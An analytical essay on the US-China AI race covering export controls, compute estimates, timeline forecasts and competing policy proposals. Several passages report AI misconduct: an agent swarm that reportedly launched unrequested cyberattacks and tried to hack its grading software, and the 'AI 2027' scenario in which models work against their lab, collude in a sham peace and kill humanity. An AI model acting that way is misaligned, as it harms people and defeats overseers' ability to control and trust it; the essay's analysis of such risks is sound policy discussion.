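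In March, Dwarkesh Patel summed up the argument as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins." Dylan Patel only half agreed, because he thinks America could stay ahead without AGI if AI revenue keeps compounding and pays for more datacenters. If the returns disappoint, America will have built datacenters that don't pay for themselves, while China continues to build its own complete chip supply chain.

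Whether China wins if AGI comes slowly depends partly on whether investment in AI crashes. Patel and Dean modeled two futures, one in which growth accelerates and the leading company builds a gigawatt a week by 2036, and one in which investment crashes around 2029. China's case is stronger after a crash because, as Shih explained, its state banks lend to companies that never have to make a profit. If AI arrives slowly but earns a lot along the way, America has the money to keep building.

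### Patel changes his mind about export controls

In his April interview with Huang, Patel said he didn't know whether selling chips to China was good, and that he liked to play devil's advocate. He had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who supports export controls, why both countries couldn't have powerful AI, so he gave Huang the opposite argument.

His example was Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Because an American lab built such a model first, it could hold the model back while American companies fixed the flaws. Patel cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth as much computing power as America. That would delay a Chinese equivalent and limit how many copies could run, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a modest amount of compute,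 of a kind China has in abundance. He thought it would be safer for American and Chinese researchers to talk, and better for America if Chinese developers used American chips.

Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, agreed with Patel's side on the facts. He wrote that the controls are holding back Chinese AI, but treated whether to keep them as a separate question.

By August, Dylan Patel's estimates had persuaded Dwarkesh Patel that China was much further behind on compute than he had realized. If China is that far behind when AI begins to automate research, he said, the controls will have been a "notable success". He added that, after adjusting for chip quality, the leading American lab might have more compute in 2028 than all of China in 2029 "or even '30".

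The arithmetic supports 2029 better than 2030. Dwarkesh Patel assumed that each leading lab would triple its compute every year, from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to 54 GW at the end of 2028. Dylan Patel thought this might be difficult. If China has 30 GW in 2028 and adds 50 GW in 2029, its 80 GW would be worth about 32 GW of American chips. Adding another 50 GW in 2030 would bring it to the equivalent of 52 GW of American chips, almost level with one lab's 54 GW.

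Dwarkesh Patel's new view also depends heavily on one forecaster, who was his roommate in March and whose company sells the data behind the estimates. And it doesn't answer the question he asked with Dean. By his standard, the controls succeed if the decisive years come before China's chip output rises sharply. If AGI comes in 2035, the controls will have delayed China, but China will have used that time to build its own industry. Dylan Patel says that Chinese chip subsidies already exceed those of the rest of the world combined.

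He also warned Patel not to attribute the whole gap to the controls, because American investors are more willing to bet on startups. The research group Epoch AI describes a deal in which investors lent $34.5 billion to supply Anthropic with more than 1 GW of Google's chips. The chip company Broadcom backed most of the loan, but investors lent $4.5 billion without its support. The loan is more than twice the size of DeepSeek's record October round. Even without controls, Chinese labs could not have bought chips on that scale when Patel visited. China's share of new compute fell while Washington was tightening the controls and American spending was booming, so we can't tell from the fall alone how much each contributed.

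### Small clusters, close models

According to Dylan Patel, the leading Chinese labs other than ByteDance, which has much more compute, have 100–200 MW each. Anthropic will have more than 5 GW by the end of 2026, at least 25 times as much as any of those smaller labs. If compute alone determined how good a model is, Chinese models would be far behind.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model not constrained by export controls, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January.

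Other measurements show a wider gap. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi trails the top closed models by 11–12 points on a separate index. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. All of these comparisons also leave out models that American labs have not released, so a model three months behind the best public one may be much further behind the best that exists.

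Dylan Patel thinks the gap is small because even the largest training runs use little of a lab's compute at any one time. The main stage of training Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 MW for about two months. A Chinese lab could just about manage that, but it would have little compute left for the experiments beforehand or for serving customers afterwards. He also thinks Chinese labs have learned from the outputs of American models, and that this will get harder as American companies sell finished work and hide the reasoning behind it. He doesn't think the difference in compute matters much yet, but it would matter much more if AI took over the experiments.

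### If AI speeds up AI research first

Dean has since changed his mind about how much time is left. He co-wrote the AI Futures Project's November forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, the 2030s will be too late for China's factories to determine who reaches AGI first.

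Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (the range was 1.3 to 3 times), with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 percent. Simple extrapolations gave Lifland and colleagues new dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They haven't worked out why the model was wrong, which is a good reason to treat those dates as rough.

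The evidence from Google DeepMind is less clear. The lab reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, but its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent, and says he wouldn't be shocked if none had arrived by the end of 2028. He also reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel therefore no longer considers the scenario in which AGI comes slowly and China wins the most likely one, though the forecasts leave it quite possible.

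An early breakthrough wouldn't decide the race either. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. China would still need chips to run many copies, so the export controls would still matter. They also want the whole industry to pause and governments to follow with an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. If only American labs paused, AGI might arrive closer to the years when Dylan Patel expects Chinese chip production to start growing rapidly.

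## How other accounts of the race use the same facts

How long American labs can safely pause depends on what would happen if China caught up, which Patel has discussed much less than chips and power. Four other accounts of the race take a position on this, and Dean helped write two of them. All four start from much the same facts, but their recommendations range from national mobilization to a deal with Beijing.

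### Aschenbrenner's mobilization

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his June 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" that AGI was plausible by 2027. Labs could then run enough copies of it to automate their own research, and he expected the copies to make a decade of algorithmic progress in about a year. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would follow before 2030. He thought that even a short lead at that point could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technological lead was against Iraq in 1991.

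He worried about Chinese industry for the same reason Patel later gave. He expected the largest training cluster of 2030 to draw about 100 GW, more than a fifth of American electricity production. China had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Chinese chips were worse than Nvidia's, but he thought China could compensate by making a lot of them. It could also steal the algorithms, or the weights of a finished model (the numbers that training produces), because the labs hardly protected them.

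Aschenbrenner therefore wanted labs to guard their secrets the way governments guard weapons designs, and he wanted the big clusters built in America even if they had to run on natural gas. He expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He thought the United States had a duty to win, since a dictatorship with superintelligence might last forever. He would offer China a share of the benefits only once the American lead was clear, because he thought that before then each side could gain so much by breaking an agreement that neither could rely on it.

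When Patel interviewed Aschenbrenner that month, they argued at length about who should be in charge. Patel was uneasy about giving superintelligence to a government and more comfortable with private companies competing. Aschenbrenner replied that a startup couldn't keep out Chinese intelligence, and that he trusted constitutional checks on a president more than a chief executive with no such checks.

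Private investors have since paid for the American clusters without a government takeover. China's share of new compute has shrunk, so Aschenbrenner seems to have overrated its ability to compete on volume. His worry about theft has held up better. Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that frontier labs are still not on track to protect themselves against a state, and that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can copy it overnight.

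### The stolen model in "AI 2027"

Theft is also central to "AI 2027", the scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, made up of smuggled chips, older chips, and domestic chips about three years behind the leading ones. China's leader then merges the main companies' research into one project under a fictional lab called DeepCent, with a giant cluster at the Tianwan nuclear plant. DeepCent has plenty of electricity but still trails OpenBrain, the story's leading American lab. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model.

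The theft narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because OpenBrain has more chips to run its automated researchers. By autumn DeepCent is about two months behind. OpenBrain then finds signs that its newest model is working against it, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the model.

In one ending of AI 2027, the committee carries on because it fears China. The American and Chinese AIs later arrange a sham peace between the two countries, and AI kills humanity in 2030. In the other ending, the committee slows down. The government pools other American labs' compute so that the country keeps its lead despite the delay, and OpenBrain builds a safer successor. China's AI makes a deal with the successor and betrays the Communist Party. Humanity survives, but a very small group of Americans holds enormous power. AI 2027 doesn't recommend either path.

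In this story, a lead is useful mainly because it gives the leader time to work on safety. Two months isn't much time, and fear of losing the lead makes the committee reckless in the first ending. The story's forecast of China's compute was close to Dylan Patel's later estimate, but its forecast of a single national project has been wrong so far, as Kroeber expected.

### A treaty in "AI 2040"

In 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which presents "Plan A", which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. Dean, one of the six authors, had said in 2025 that he was preparing a scenario with longer timelines, and this may be the result. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* therefore doesn't support the idea that AGI will come slowly and that China will win by default.

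Under Plan A, the two governments ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each checks that the other is complying. They spend the decade learning to make AI safe and spreading its power widely. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans do paid work.

The plan lets AI improve mainly through more compute and restricts progress on algorithms, because a new algorithm can leak to a secret project, while inspectors can count chips. A government that wanted to cheat would have to divert chips from known datacenters, and the planners think the other side would probably notice. Even a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give a cheater little advantage while everyone else was openly running far more. The same cluster would be more dangerous under a complete shutdown, because the cheater would have few rivals.

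It is harder to say whether governments would sign. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the plan depends on American leaders accepting, by about 2028, that superintelligence is coming and that it can't be separated from relations with China. The commenter also doubted that a government that believed this would leave the technology in private hands. Both seem to me to be real obstacles to signing a deal, but neither shows that a deal would fail once signed.

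### Amodei's limited slowdown

Unlike the other writers, Dario Amodei runs a frontier lab and can slow it down himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting to. The first is that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, and had tried to hack the software that graded them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months.

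He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but he hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

Because of China, Amodei wants any slowdown in AI development to be "limited by the lead" that American companies have. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run the safety risks that American labs are trying to prevent. He thinks that if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. To protect the American lead, he would keep chips and chipmaking machines from China, tighten the labs' security,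 and stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American models without permission.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Shultz also considers copying outputs a commercial problem, not a military one. Amodei's company would benefit from several of the measures he recommends. The account of the Shenzhen researcher whose lab gave risks no thought supports Amodei, but a single anecdote is weak evidence.

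A bigger problem for Amodei's plan is his own condition that a slowdown last no longer than the US lead. Chinese models are only months behind, so the slowdown probably can't last a year or two unless the lead grows first or China slows down too.

Parrack tries to avoid this problem by measuring the American lead in compute, which he puts at about nine to one. The leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Researchers can't use all of it efficiently in parallel, so he estimates that the advantage makes research only about 1.9 times as fast. But a lab with 3.5 times the compute could match its rival's research compute with less than 30 percent of its own, or use twice as much as the rival on research and still have over 40 percent left for safety and for serving customers.

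This is the best argument that America can slow down without falling behind, but it assumes that China can't steal the results and that the export controls hold. Parrack accepts the first condition and counts having time to improve security as one of the benefits of slowing down.

Anthropic's actual measures are modest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60–90 days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and restates his third step as talks with China combined with firm export controls.

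### Is it a race?

All four accounts treat the two countries as rivals for the same prize. Companies have helped popularize that idea in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper ad that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed to President Trump the day after his inauguration in 2025. The ad read "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the Chinese threat to argue against safety regulation.

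Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", accepts that the race matters but rejects Andreessen's conclusion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he argues that safety rules have too small an effect to decide the race. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he estimates that the rules would add at most 1–2 percent to training costs, while export policy could leave America with anywhere from 1.7 to 30 times China's compute. His argument covers rules about testing and reporting, but not a slowdown like Amodei's, which would mean losing time.

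A more basic objection is that China may be pursuing something else. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes Chinese national programs that aim to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In another analysis, Brookings describes China as running several races at once. Bauschard similarly argues that "lead" can mean different things, since one country can have the best model while the other has more robots or uses AI better in its factories. None of these leads has to produce the others.

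Chang Che argues from history in *The New Yorker* that the first to innovate rarely wins. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives an example in his 2024 book "Technology and the Rise of Great Powers". Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but Ding attributes America's rise to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through its industries. On this view, China could be months behind on models and still gain more from AI than America does.

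The best reply is that AI could improve itself, unlike earlier inventions. If AI research ran ten times as fast once AI did it, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner predicted, a rival four months behind would be more than three years behind at the old rate of progress. The rival would also speed up when it reached the same point, but the leader could use those four months to find flaws in the rival's software or design better weapons, even if the rival were not racing.

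That could make a short lead decisive, but only if research keeps accelerating when compute limits experiments, the rival fails to steal the results, and the leader turns software into real power before the rival responds. Bauschard also asks why an AI powerful enough to overturn the balance between states would stay under its own state's control. The race framing poorly describes most of what China is doing today, but it would describe the months after AI takes over AI research much better. The two sides of this argument are often talking about different periods.

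Acting early on the framing is also risky. Bauschard notes that a large American lead could make Beijing think its chance to act is running out, and tempt it to move against Taiwan or sabotage American labs. Todd's warning about a US state project is a milder version of the same concern.

### Plenty of power, few chips

The accounts are easiest to compare under the same assumptions about China. Suppose that in 2028 it has all the electricity it needs and a tenth of the world's AI chips. Aschenbrenner, "AI 2027" and Amodei all expect AGI early, so their entries for 2036 extend their reasoning to a date they didn't discuss.

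| Account | If AGI arrives in 2028 | If AGI arrives in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Dean | America wins, and China's spare power sits idle | China is the favorite if its chipmakers have caught up |
| Aschenbrenner | America wins if it guards its secrets; otherwise the race is close | China's faster construction counts for more, so mobilization is more urgent |
| "AI 2027" | China steals a model but stays behind; fear of losing a small lead may cause disaster | With equal compute, neither side can safely slow down alone |
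| AI Futures Project's Plan A | The two governments must agree almost at once | A deal has more time to form, but China has more chips of its own to inspect |
| Amodei | America can slow down by as much as its lead | If the lead has gone, only an agreement with China allows any slowdown |

In the 2028 column, spare electricity hardly matters, and China's best chance is to steal a model. Even then, it would lack the chips to run many copies.

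Patel's long-timelines argument depends more on China's chip production than on its power supply. If China still has only a tenth of the chips in 2036, its spare power will still be unused and the predictions will barely change. If it makes as many good chips as America and its allies, the country that can power them sooner will have the advantage, and that is probably China.

If AGI arrives late, an agreement also becomes more necessary and harder to check. As long as China imports or smuggles many of its best chips, foreign sales records and seizures can help estimate how many it has. They would be much less useful for counting chips made in its own factories.

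### What Trump and Xi agreed to

At their summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. The leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

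Trump and Xi did not agree to limit anything at their summit. Mills (2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying the meeting produced "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control".

Xi's words sound closer to Plan A than Trump's do, but less than two weeks earlier, when Amodei and other American executives called for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry dismissed their call as "fearmongering". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports this reaction, and Singer attributes it partly to China's opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. He thinks Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behavior in their own models.

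The leaders' positions had changed little by 19 November, when Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). It is unclear whether the round of talks due that month took place.

Both governments seem to want warning of accidents without slowing down. An incident channel requires little of Washington and leaves American companies free to keep their lead. Beijing can call for cooperation and human control while it catches up, but a slowdown that kept it behind would be against its interests. This is compatible with a race, though not much like the all-out mobilization Aschenbrenner expected. It is also far from a treaty, since with a hotline each side learns of the other's accidents only if the other chooses to call.
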